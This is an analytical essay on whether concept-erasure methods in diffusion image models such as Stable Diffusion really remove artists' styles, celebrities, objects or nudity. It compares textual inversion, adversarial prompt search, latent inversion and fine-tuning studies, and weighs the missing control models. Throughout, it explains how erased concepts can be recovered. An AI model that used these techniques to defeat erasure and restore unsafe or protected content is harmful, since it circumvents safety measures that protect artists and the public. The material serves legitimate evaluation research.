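Suppose a model that has had Van Gogh's style removed is given the prompt "thick swirling strokes, blue and yellow night" and produces an image that looks like a Van Gogh. The model may have retained some knowledge of his style, or it may only have a general ability to render paint. The image is stronger evidence of retained knowledge if a control model never trained on his work rarely produces a similar one from the same prompt.

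Short descriptions produced the target style in 18.6% of pictures before the MACE edit and 11.6% after it. If a control model never trained on the style also reached 11%, almost none of the remaining success would be residual knowledge, but if it reached only 1%, nearly all of it would be. Wei and colleagues had no such control, and neither did Moon and colleagues or Pham and colleagues, so the share of the 11.6% that comes from residual knowledge is unknown.

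The most useful prompts are therefore those that often produce the style in the unedited model but would rarely produce it in a control never trained on the artist's work. Descriptions of celebrities fail the first condition. The unedited model produced the right face from only 4% of the short ones, so a failure after the edit is very weak evidence that the edit removed anything. Generic descriptions of brushwork probably fail the second. Titles of lesser-known works look more promising when the prompt also asks for a new subject. Given the title *The Night Café*, a model never trained on the painting would be unlikely to give a harbour its harsh reds and greens, unless it had learned them from copies and imitations. Neither Moon and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested titles separately.

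A clean result also proves less than the number of prompts suggests. If the style appears in none of the pictures from 10,000 prompts, the true rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. But this limit applies only to prompts from the same source. If one language model wrote them all from the same instructions, the limit doesn't cover misspellings, nicknames or painting titles, let alone inputs found by automated search or learned word vectors. A developer who knows the prompts in advance can also add them to the erase list. With UCE this takes seconds, and the model would then pass the test without having lost anything else.

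Testing with reworded prompts also has a more basic limit. Some captions were blank during training, so some of what the model learned from Van Gogh's paintings was never tied to words, and no prompt is sure to reach it.

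## Does the style come back from inputs other than ordinary prompts?

A researcher can also steer an image model without ordinary words, by supplying a vector that no word produces, a chosen starting noise or a half-finished picture. In most tests that use these inputs, the researcher keeps the weights fixed, searches for an input that brings the style back, and uses the success rate to measure what the edit left behind.

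Finding an input that brings back the erased style usually requires pictures in that style, so the style may come from those pictures rather than from the model.

### Learning a word for the style

STEREO recovers concepts through textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022 so that users could put things of their own, which the model has no word for, into generated pictures. A new vector $v$ takes the place of a word in the prompt, and the software adjusts it until the network estimates the noise in the example pictures as well as possible:

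$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the prompt with the new vector $v$ in it. This is the ordinary training loss, except that the optimization updates $v$ instead of the network's weights. Methods such as ESD and UCE constrain the network at the vectors for the artist's name, so the search can still try any other vector.

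*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a newly learned word could bring back a removed style. It covered seven removal methods: ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia, SLD and negative prompts. The styles included those of Van Gogh, Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade, and six pictures were enough to learn a word for each.

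They then asked 50 people to make 96 judgements each of the results. For each judgement, a rater saw five real works by an artist and one other picture, and rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that it had the same style. Across the seven methods, pictures that the edited models made from the artist's name averaged 1.31, and pictures made from the learned word averaged 3.7.

The edited model scored higher with the learned word than the unedited model did with the artist's name. Recovering what the edit hid can't by itself explain that. Either the name was a poor prompt for the style even before the edit, or the six pictures added something the original model lacked.

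For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the right object in 77.9% of the unedited model's pictures. After ESD, this fell to 0.2% when the prompt used the object's name, but returned to 60.1% when it used the learned word. The corresponding figures were 2.9% and 59.4% for UCE, and 0.04% and 45.5% for Concept Ablation. Results for Forget-Me-Not varied by object, with gas pumps coming back in 80.4% of pictures and churches and springer spaniels in none. Pham and colleagues note that the few models on which the search failed could also produce poor pictures for unrelated prompts.

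Two of the seven methods, negative prompts and SLD, don't change the weights, so the knowledge is certainly still there. Yet plain textual inversion failed to recover it from either until Pham and colleagues rewrote the objective to account for how these methods steer generation. The objects then came back about as often as in the unedited model (76.2% and 79.5%). So a failed search for a concept is weak evidence that it was removed.

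The results for styles are also less surprising than they look, because at least six of the seven methods did not change the layers that produce most of the image. To erase the artists, Pham and colleagues used versions of ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia that change only the cross-attention layers, and two other methods change no weights at all.

A learned vector needn't correspond to anything a person could type. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which automatically searches for adversarial prompts made of real tokens. The style tests include prompts for rooftops in Paris and a wheatfield with cypresses, both "by vincent van gogh", on models edited with ESD and Forget-Me-Not. The paper concludes that such models remain vulnerable to subtle changes in the prompt. The artist's name stays in the prompt, however, so a successful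 attack may only mean that the extra tokens undid the name's redirection.

### Finding the noise behind a painting

Latent inversion looks for a starting noise from which the model reproduces a given painting. If the software adds no fresh randomness during generation, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, so the process can run approximately backwards from the painting to find that noise.

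Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, ran it on nine erasure methods and six concepts, including Van Gogh and four kinds of object. Reproducing a painting wasn't enough for them, since the noise might be so odd that it would never come up by chance. They therefore also measured how likely the noise was. Normal starting noise consists of $n = 16{,}384$ independent Gaussian numbers, so the negative log-likelihood of a noise $z$ is

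$$\mathrm{NLL}(z) = \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

They computed this for the noises behind a set $E$ of pictures of the erased concept, for those behind a reference set $R$ of everyday photographs, and for ordinary random noise $\mathcal{N}$. The relative distance compares the three:

$$d(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}$$

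The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into another. A value of 1 means the erased pictures need noise no more unusual than the photographs do. A high value means the model could produce the erased pictures only from very unusual noise, which is what a successful erasure should achieve. Rusanovsky and colleagues use a value of 43 to illustrate a model that has really forgotten.

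In a second experiment, the researchers looked for at least ten clearly different noises for each of five pictures per concept. These are the relative distances for Van Gogh, including those for AdvUnlearn, which trains the model to withstand adversarial prompts.

| Model | One noise per picture | Ten noises per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.76 | 4.89 |
| ESD | 1.77 | 6.57 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.70 | 6.07 |
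| UCE | 1.51 | 5.18 |
| SPM | 1.37 | 4.85 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.33 | 5.18 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 1.18 | 4.51 |

In the first experiment, no method made the Van Gogh pictures noticeably less likely than they were under the unedited model. A detector found his style in 88% of each model's reproductions, including the unedited model's. The second experiment weakly suggests that ESD and Concept Ablation made his pictures less likely, but it used only five pictures.

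Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods did not truly erase the concepts. The Van Gogh results are consistent with that conclusion, but a measure that couldn't detect erasure would give the same results. Ruling this out requires testing a model known to lack the style, and the only comparison here is with a model known to have it.

There are reasons to doubt the measure. In the unedited model, the relative distance was 2.06 for churches but 0.52 for the tench, a fish, even though Rusanovsky and colleagues write that a value below 1 indicates that something is wrong with the model. The relative distance apparently depends a good deal on the kind of picture. The likelihood formula also uses only the length of $z$, so a vector in which the outline of a painting was still visible would count as likely if it had the right length.

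Inversion can reproduce a picture that nobody would say the model had learned. Rusanovsky and colleagues took a model with churches erased, cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled the squares and inverted the result. The model reproduced the shuffled picture well enough that, with the squares back in order, its CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% below that of the original. A classifier's confidence, however, fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

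The likelihood check did flag a problem in this case. By the formula, the noise for the shuffled picture is about seven standard deviations above the average for random noise, and the noise for the intact church is about two below it.

### A network that knows nothing

Rusanovsky and colleagues gave the model a caption during inversion. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, kept the prompt empty throughout, so an edit that changes how the model responds to the artist's name would have little to act on. In their Van Gogh example, ordinary inversion failed on the edited model when the prompt was "Van Gogh style". With an empty prompt, it came closer to the original picture but lost the style because small errors built up from step to step. When TINA corrected the error at each step, the style returned. Xiang and colleagues called such a reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual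 knowledge persists.

People use inversion to edit their own photographs, which no model was trained on, so a model can evidently reproduce pictures it never learned.

An extreme case shows why. In the deterministic sampler that these studies use, one step of generation is

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta .$$

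A network that has learned nothing can still output *The Starry Night* if the starting vector is a faint copy of it. If the network always estimates the noise as zero, both terms with $\epsilon_\theta$ disappear and each step only multiplies the latent by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$. Together, the steps multiply the starting vector by $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, where $T$ is the noisiest step, so $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$ becomes exactly $z_0$, the latent of the painting.

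The trick can be detected because its starting vector is much shorter than real noise. If $\bar\alpha_T$ is 0.005 and the entries of the picture's latent have an average square of about 1, the squared length of the faint copy is about 82, compared with about 16,384 for real noise.

Five months after *TINA*, the same group reported this kind of failure in practice. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, found that unconstrained inversion could make even a randomly initialised network reproduce the target. They now penalise paths on which the squared length of the latent falls far below what the noise recipe predicts,

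$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2 = \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,n .$$

They report that the penalty suppresses the false reconstructions, but the erased concepts still come back in tests on twelve erasure methods. They are also more cautious than before, calling this "stronger evidence" that edits cut the link between text and picture but leave the visual knowledge in place.

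The random network is the most useful control in this line of work, because it showed that a model could pass one test without having learned anything. But a random network can't paint at all, so a model trained on everything except Van Gogh could still pass a test that the random network fails. Such a model can paint boats, cypresses and thick brushwork, and might well reproduce his pictures from noise of normal length. The penalty also depends only on length, like the likelihood used by Rusanovsky and colleagues, so it can miss a picture hidden in a vector of normal length.

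### Several tests on the same edited models

Results from different studies are hard to compare because each used its own models and pictures. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues applied the same series of tests to seven erasure methods. They erased ten objects and three styles (Van Gogh's, Picasso's and Andy Warhol's) from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Besides textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, the paper used three kinds of test that don't optimise any input. In the first, the unedited model carried out the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the picture. In the second, the edited model filled a hole in the middle of a picture of the erased concept. The third added extra noise at every step of generation, which can move the picture off the denoising path created by the edit.

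The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead shows how often it recognised concepts that should have survived, so higher is better there.

| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
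| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The methods are within five percentage points of each other with a plain prompt, but differ by seventy under textual inversion. UCE rises from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the unedited model's 78%, while gradient ascent stays at 0.6%.

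These averages are weak evidence about styles. According to the main text, they cover all thirteen concepts, but according to the appendix, the classifier results leave out the styles, and CLIP similarity was used instead of an artist classifier. The paper gives no separate figures for the three styles. Even if the averages include them, UCE's 71.2% could come entirely from the objects, if those were recovered about 93% of the time.

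The limited evidence on painting consists of example pictures. With UCE, Van Gogh's style returned when the unedited model had done only 5 of the 50 steps. With the task vector, the model recognisably filled in the missing part of *The Starry Night*.

The hole-filling test is weaker than it sounds, because the hole covers only 19% of the picture and the classifier judged the whole picture. It could therefore recognise the object from the unaltered part, and it recognised the object in 62% to 69% of cases for every method. CLIP scores for the filled area alone give a different order, in which ESD-u did better than gradient ascent (23.9 against 24.8, where lower is better). When the test is used for a style, the surrounding picture also supplies the strokes and colours, which a model might continue even if it had never seen the artist's work.

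Another problem with the figures for extra noise is that Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one closest to the concept by CLIP score. With UCE, a plain prompt succeeded 4.4% of the time. If 24 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time, even without extra noise. They aren't independent, since some prompts and concepts are much easier than others, but picking the best of 24 could still explain a good part of the rise to 21.9%. A fairer comparison is with standard samplers that also add randomness, which reached 17% to 18% for UCE and 13% to 14% for ESD-u. Compared with these, the extra noise made little difference for UCE and roughly doubled the rate for ESD-u.

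This test does have one advantage over textual inversion, which is that nobody gives the model any pictures.

### Avoidance, destruction and the cases in between

Lu and colleagues use the tests to support their distinction between guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Avoidance redirects the prompt away from the concept. With destruction, the prompt still points towards the concept, but the model is unlikely to generate images of it and produces something similar instead.

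The two should therefore look different during erasure. Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at increasing strengths of erasure and tracked their average position in CLIP's embedding space. With gradient ascent and the task vector, the pictures moved steadily away from the original and tended to settle on one consistent substitute. With ESD, they moved towards what the model generates from an empty prompt, became more varied, and then changed little as the edit grew stronger. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. Concept Ablation, for instance, should do so because it gives the name a fixed new meaning.

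The distinction works well at the extremes. The style comes back in every test in the table after erasure with UCE or ESD-x, and in hardly any after gradient ascent. The methods in between are harder to classify.

RECE looks almost as robust as gradient ascent under UnlearnDiffAtk (7.2% against 6.5%) but almost as weak as UCE under textual inversion. STEREO resists textual inversion, but its rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unedited model does ten steps instead of five. These results fit how the methods work. RECE blocks routes to the style that it can compute from the cross-attention matrices. STEREO trains against learned word vectors, so it does well on a test that resembles its training, but it doesn't train against half-finished images. The task vector scores low on most of the tests, but its *Starry Night* suggests that it didn't remove everything either.

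So "avoidance" and "destruction" describe a model's response to one kind of input better than they describe a method. It is also somewhat circular to call an erasure destructive because tests failed to recover the concept, and then to explain that failure by the destruction. Lu and colleagues show example pictures in which extra noise brought back a church even from models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO, where textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk both failed.

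They also sketch a proof that, if weak traces of an erased concept remain, extra noise gives the concept a probability above zero. But Gaussian noise gives practically every picture a probability above zero, even in a model that never saw the concept, so only the size of the probability can distinguish a model that keeps traces of the concept from one that never saw it.

The three methods that best resisted textual inversion kept only 52% to 60% of the other concepts, while the four weaker ones kept 70% to 75%. After gradient ascent and STEREO had erased Van Gogh's style, the models' pictures of churches and their pictures in Picasso's style deteriorated most.

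General damage explains only part of the low recovery rate after gradient ascent. The gradient ascent model kept about 70% as many of the other concepts as the UCE model did. If that damage were the only difference between the two models, textual inversion should have recovered the erased concepts about 50% of the time, but it recovered them 0.6% of the time.

That still doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Textual inversion searches for a word that lowers the denoising loss on pictures of the concept, and gradient ascent raises that same loss. The method may have blocked only this search and left knowledge that a little more training could easily recover.

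### Does the learned word bring the style with it?

Researchers have also applied learned words to video models. In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue that their test can't introduce anything new because the weights stay frozen, so any recovery "must originate from information already encoded in the frozen parameters".

Bringing the style back with a learned vector doesn't prove that the model still held it, because the vector also holds information learned from examples of the style. How much an input can hold depends on its type. A starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the picture's latent, so it can contain the whole picture. A word vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768, which is far too few for a detailed copy of six paintings but probably enough for a description such as "thick curved strokes, strong yellow on blue, dark outlines". A string of five real tokens holds much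 less, under 80 bits, because CLIP's vocabulary has only about 49,000 tokens.

The smaller the input that brings the style back, the more of the style must come from the model itself. But if the model can paint in many styles, even a short description can specify one of them, so a test with a small input still needs a control.

Pham and colleagues ran the control that addresses the objection most directly. They trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without the zeros, and used textual inversion to learn a word for zero in each. The learned word worked worse in the model trained without zeros. This small-scale comparison with a model never trained on the concept shows that a learned word can't simply supply whatever the examples contain.

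Their other control used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four film characters. Searches of the model's training collection found many copies of Sonic and Miles Morales, few if any of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spiderman 2099, whose film came out after the collection was made. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099. The result is stronger because both, like Miles Morales, are variants of Spider-Man, so the model had plenty of related material to build on.

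Both controls consist of example pictures without measured success rates. Worse results can still be partial successes, so the size of the gap matters. A painter's style may well be easier to assemble from related material than a digit or a costume. A model trained on Sisley and Loiseau might need only six Monets to find the right mixture.

Pham and colleagues learned a word for Van Gogh on an edited model, then put it into the original model, where it also produced his style. They take this as further evidence that the edit only remapped the concept. The result does show that the word works with more than the edited weights, but a good description of Van Gogh's style would also work in both models, wherever it came from. They also found that the learned words can be combined with new scenes. This makes it unlikely that the model just copies the example pictures, but it doesn't show whether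 the style came from the edited model or from the learned word.

Lu and colleagues gave textual inversion 100 pictures of each concept, but it almost always failed to bring the concept back after gradient ascent. The model still drew other concepts correctly about half the time, so the failure suggests that the pictures aren't enough on their own. This makes the result useful as a control, although Lu and colleagues didn't intend it as one.

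Xie and colleagues' video study compares the original model, the edited model and the edited model with learned tokens, but it doesn't include a model trained without the concept. It tests objects, celebrities and nudity, but no art styles. On CogVideoX-2B, a text-to-video model, the success rate for ten objects was 56.2% before erasure. T2VUnlearning, which edits the weights, reduced it to 7.4%, and the learned tokens raised it only to 10.3%. When negative prompts were used for erasure instead, the tokens raised the rate from 25.0% to 35.0%.

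Human raters didn't confirm even these gains. Their average score for how recognisable the objects were fell from 0.70 to 0.52 with T2VUnlearning and from 1.22 to 0.84 with negative prompts. The score rose only with SAFREE, which steers the network's activations. Xie and colleagues attribute this to known differences between automatic measures and human judgement. The learned tokens may also have triggered the classifier without bringing back the object.

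In the study's videos, an erased parachute flickered in and out with negative prompts and SAFREE, even before any search, so checking a single frame could easily miss it. A painter's style might also return in only some frames, but nobody has tested this here.

The objection doesn't matter much for edits confined to the cross-attention layers. The other layers haven't changed, so most of the ability to paint like Van Gogh must remain, and textual inversion only confirms this. The objection does matter for edits that change the whole network, such as gradient ascent and task vectors. Interpreting a 6% recovery rate for a painter's style after such an edit would require running the same search with the same pictures on a model trained without that painter's work, which none of the studies of learned words did.

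## How fast is the style relearned, compared with a model that never saw it?

A relearning test changes the model's weights, unlike the search for a learned word. The tester trains the erased model further on some pictures, stops at intervals to prompt for "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh", and records how soon the style returns. The pictures can be a few of Van Gogh's works or ones unrelated to him.

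A cheap way to run the test is to train a LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and training changes only these two matrices. Even at the lowest rank, $r = 1$, a LoRA for one of Stable Diffusion 1.4's smallest cross-attention key matrices (320 × 768) has 1,088 numbers, compared with 768 in a learned word. A LoRA usually covers many matrices, so it can store much more information from the example pictures than a learned word can.

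A style's quick return shows that the model kept the knowledge only if a model without it would have learned the style more slowly. The usual reasoning infers this from the quick return alone. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay about language models, argues that a little training restores a suppressed capability because "the weights are already primed for it", so training only has to reconnect the input to a structure that is still there. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) applies this reasoning to image models. Light fine-tuning restored concepts that UCE and ESD had suppressed, and the paper concludes that the two methods don't really remove the internal representations.

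### Faces that return after training on other faces

An erased concept can also come back when nobody is trying to recover it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this "concept resurgence". They erased concepts with seven methods, then fine-tuned the edited models on randomly chosen material of the same kind, leaving out the erased concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. For five of the methods, the table shows how often automatic judges found the erased concept in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

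| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Pictures of other actors can't teach a network what Andrew Garfield looks like, so if his erased face returns after training on them, it must have come from something still in the weights. This kind of resurgence is better evidence of residual knowledge than relearning from the artist's own works, and it depends much less on comparison with a model that never saw the artist's work. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 training steps with 250 pictures were enough to start a resurgence.

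Sometimes the model generated the erased concept when the prompt didn't ask for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues had erased cars, but when they prompted for an aeroplane, a concept they had meant to keep, the model generated a car.

UCE's results hardly changed in either test. A tester who trained only on harmless pictures would therefore rank UCE as the most thorough of the five methods, although textual inversion easily brings back what UCE erased. While resurgence is good evidence that knowledge remains, its absence is very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

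Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because it maps the name directly to a broader concept, whereas MACE works on the words around the name. The way gradient descent works may also contribute, though this is a guess that none of these studies tested. For a training example with embedding $c$, one step changes a cross-attention matrix by a multiple of $\delta c^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error that reaches the matrix's output. The output for an erased name $c_{\text{old}}$ then changes in proportion to $\delta\,(c \cdot c_{\text{old}})$. UCE explicitly preserves the outputs for other names, so there is little error to correct when training on those names. ESD has no preserve list and disturbs neighbouring concepts more, so training that repairs them may also undo part of the erasure.

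Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a proof, for a simplified model in which the noise estimate is just a matrix times the noisy picture, $Wz_t$. In their model, a successful erasure means that $W$ outputs nothing in the directions that belong to the concept. They prove that fine-tuning pushes $W$ back into those directions if the new training data overlap with them at all. The gradient is short enough to write out. With $P_C$ as the projection onto the concept's directions,

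$$P_C\,\nabla_W L = 2\,P_C\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[z_t z_t^\top] - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I\big) = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C ,$$

because $P_C W = 0$ after the erasure. The fine-tuning pictures have dropped out of the result. The push comes from the random noise in the training recipe, which covers every direction, and it would start out the same for pictures of actors or of gravel. It teaches the matrix to estimate noise in those directions, as any working diffusion model must. If the new pictures contain nothing there, the fully trained matrix treats everything in those directions as noise and removes it. So the proof explains why this kind of edit is unstable, but it doesn't explain how a particular face comes back.

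### Fauvists, Impressionists and the return of Van Gogh

The experiments on resurgence covered celebrities, objects, a film character and unsafe content, but not styles. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) did test styles, and reports that erased concepts return even after training with general or unrelated prompts.

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, researchers erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on ten other styles or themes in sequence, with 50 pictures for each and eight passes through each set. A language model chose the ten for their varying similarity to Van Gogh, and they included Fauvism, Impressionism, Cubism and "Vivid and Expressive Landscape". The paper's supplement reports that a classifier found Van Gogh's style in 98% of the unedited model's 100 test pictures.

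| Method | After erasure | After 4 styles | After 7 styles | After 10 styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 96% | 93% | 89% | 94% |
| SPM | 73% | 46% | 42% | 75% |
| UCE | 31% | 53% | 51% | 53% |
| SalUn | 15% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| EraseDiff | 13% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| ESD-u | 8% | 29% | 43% | 44% |
| Receler | 0% | 7% | 7% | 13% |

Concept Ablation and SPM had not suppressed the style, so there was little to revive. SalUn, EraseDiff and ESD-u had suppressed it, but much of it returned within four styles. Receler held up best, as it did against reworded prompts. SPM's rate fell and then recovered for no obvious reason, which shows how much the rate can vary.

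But these pictures had something in common with Van Gogh's work. Fauvist and Expressionist painters used strong colour and visible strokes, partly under his influence, and his late work could almost be described as vivid, expressive landscapes. Stable Diffusion 3, which made the training pictures, may also have given them some of his style. George and colleagues used negative prompts and a classifier to keep the erased concept out, but a classifier can reject an obvious Van Gogh and still accept a picture with half of his features.

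The test prompts add to the problem. All 20 contain "Van Gogh style", and nine also contain "swirling". A model that had learned to paint vivid landscapes, but not Van Gogh's style, might satisfy the classifier from the description alone. Testing a model never trained on Van Gogh, after the same fine-tuning, would show how often this happens, but George and colleagues didn't have one.

Their results for golf balls are easier to interpret. They trained on pictures of objects such as golf clubs, footballs and yoga mats, again excluding the erased object. The rate for golf balls rose from 0% to 54% after ESD-u and from 0% to 46% after SalUn, but only from 1% to 11% after UCE. Some golf balls may have slipped past the filter, but pictures of footballs and yoga mats contain very little information about dimples. For a painter, the equivalent would be to train on ordinary photographs. If thick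 swirling strokes came back, they would be very unlikely to have come from the photographs.

### When one erasure undoes another

Erasing a second artist's style also changes the weights, so it can affect the first style as further training would. This may explain why the first style partly returned in the UnlearnCanvas tests as the developers erased five more.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, studied the same problem over as many as 300 deletions. They deleted single photographs, rather than styles, one after another from a model trained on celebrity faces. They counted a photograph as forgotten if the model's attempt to recover it scored below 0.7 when compared with the original by a copy-detection measure, and checked again after the last deletion.

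With EraseDiff, 12% of the forgotten photographs had reappeared after 50 deletions and 54% after 300. With ReTrack, the share rose from 2% to 50%, while with SISS, which balances forgetting against the quality of other pictures, it reached only 8%. Later deletions didn't use the earlier photographs again, so the faces that reappeared came from the model's weights, unless the recovery procedure itself supplied them.

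Some photographs were more likely to reappear than others, and Kim and colleagues could partly predict which. Right after a deletion, they made small changes to the photograph to look for a nearby version that the model could denoise more easily. The bigger the improvement they found, the more likely the photograph was to reappear (the rank correlations with its highest later similarity score were between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the method). Their method, LASTING, therefore aims each deletion at the nearby version that is easiest to denoise instead of the photograph itself. After 300 deletions with LASTING, 3% of the deleted photographs had reappeared.

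It is unclear how much of this carries over to styles. For a photograph, "nearby" means slightly different pixel values, but a style has no single picture to search around.

### Making the model hard to retrain

A developer who expects users to retrain the model can prepare for it during the erasure. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) simulate the retraining and adjust the weights to make relearning harder.

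Let $F$ be pictures of the erased concept, $R$ the pictures to preserve, and $\theta'$ the weights after a simulated attempt to relearn $F$. In addition to the ordinary erasure, Gao and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L(\theta';F) - \zeta\,\big[L(\theta';R) - L(\theta;R)\big].$$

The first term rewards a model that is still bad at the concept after retraining. The second rewards one that has become worse at everything else. For a single retraining step of size $\tau$, $\theta' = \theta - \tau g_F$, where $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. A first-order expansion then gives

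$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L(\theta;F) + \tau\,\lVert g_F\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\; g_F^{\top} g_R .$$

Minimising $-L(\theta;F)$ is gradient ascent on $L(\theta;F)$. A small $\lVert g_F\rVert^2$ means the first steps of retraining change little. A negative $g_F^\top g_R$ means a step towards the erased concept damages the skills the user wants to keep. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. In their example with nudity, a model protected in this way drew "woman" without any human features after one step of retraining, then recovered somewhat over the next eleven steps.

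The method was tested on the styles of Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan in SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models. After 100 steps of training on pictures in the erased style, the model with ordinary ESD-u produced that style again, and the protected model did not. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no style scores.

In the nudity tests, the protection delayed relearning but did not prevent it. With ordinary ESD-u, retraining raised the share of nude pictures from 6% to 22% after 100 steps and 35% after 300. The protected model went from 0% to 13% and 26%. It reached 24% after 200 steps, slightly above the ordinary model's share after 100. So a user needed roughly twice as many steps, which isn't much of an obstacle when a hundred steps take little compute.

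A developer can make a model slow to retrain without removing the artist's style, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the style was removed.

### Teaching painters to a model that knew photographs

To judge whether an erased model relearns a style quickly, we need to compare it with a model that never saw the style. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built a model that can help with this comparison, although their purpose was to find out whether an image generator needs any paintings in its training data.

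The researchers started with a large collection of photographs with machine-written captions. They removed pictures whose captions mentioned art, then those that CLIP rated as similar to words such as "painting" or "sketch". This left 9.11 million photographs. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of them and found about 70 that showed some kind of artwork, mostly sculptures, installations and logos, but no paintings. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit when a sample contains no cases, up to 3 in 10,000 could still be paintings. That would be about 2,700 in the whole collection, or very few per painter if they were spread across all the painters in history.

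They trained the denoising network from scratch on these photographs, and the autoencoder on a mixture of these photographs and a second filtered set. For the text encoder they used BERT, which had learned from text alone, instead of CLIP, which had learned from pictures of art. The model otherwise has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.4, and took 11,432 GPU-hours to train, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion.

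Then they taught it 17 artists' styles, one LoRA per artist, from 9 to 50 paintings each (22 on average). The training minimises two losses. Let $C$ be a caption of what a painting shows, and $C^*$ the same caption followed by "in the style of V* art", where V* is a new token. The LoRA's weights are $\theta'$, and the base model's are $\theta$. The style loss is the ordinary training loss for the painting with the longer caption:

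$$L_S = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(z_t,t,C^*) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

The content loss keeps the adapted model close to the original one when the caption doesn't mention the style:

$$L_C = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(z_t,t,C) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,C) \rVert^2, \qquad L = L_S + w\,L_C$$

Without the second term, the LoRA could reduce the loss by making every picture look like a painting, and the token V* would carry no information. Ren and colleagues set $w = 50$, which raised the style score from 0.14 at $w = 0$ to 0.29 in a test on repainting photographs.

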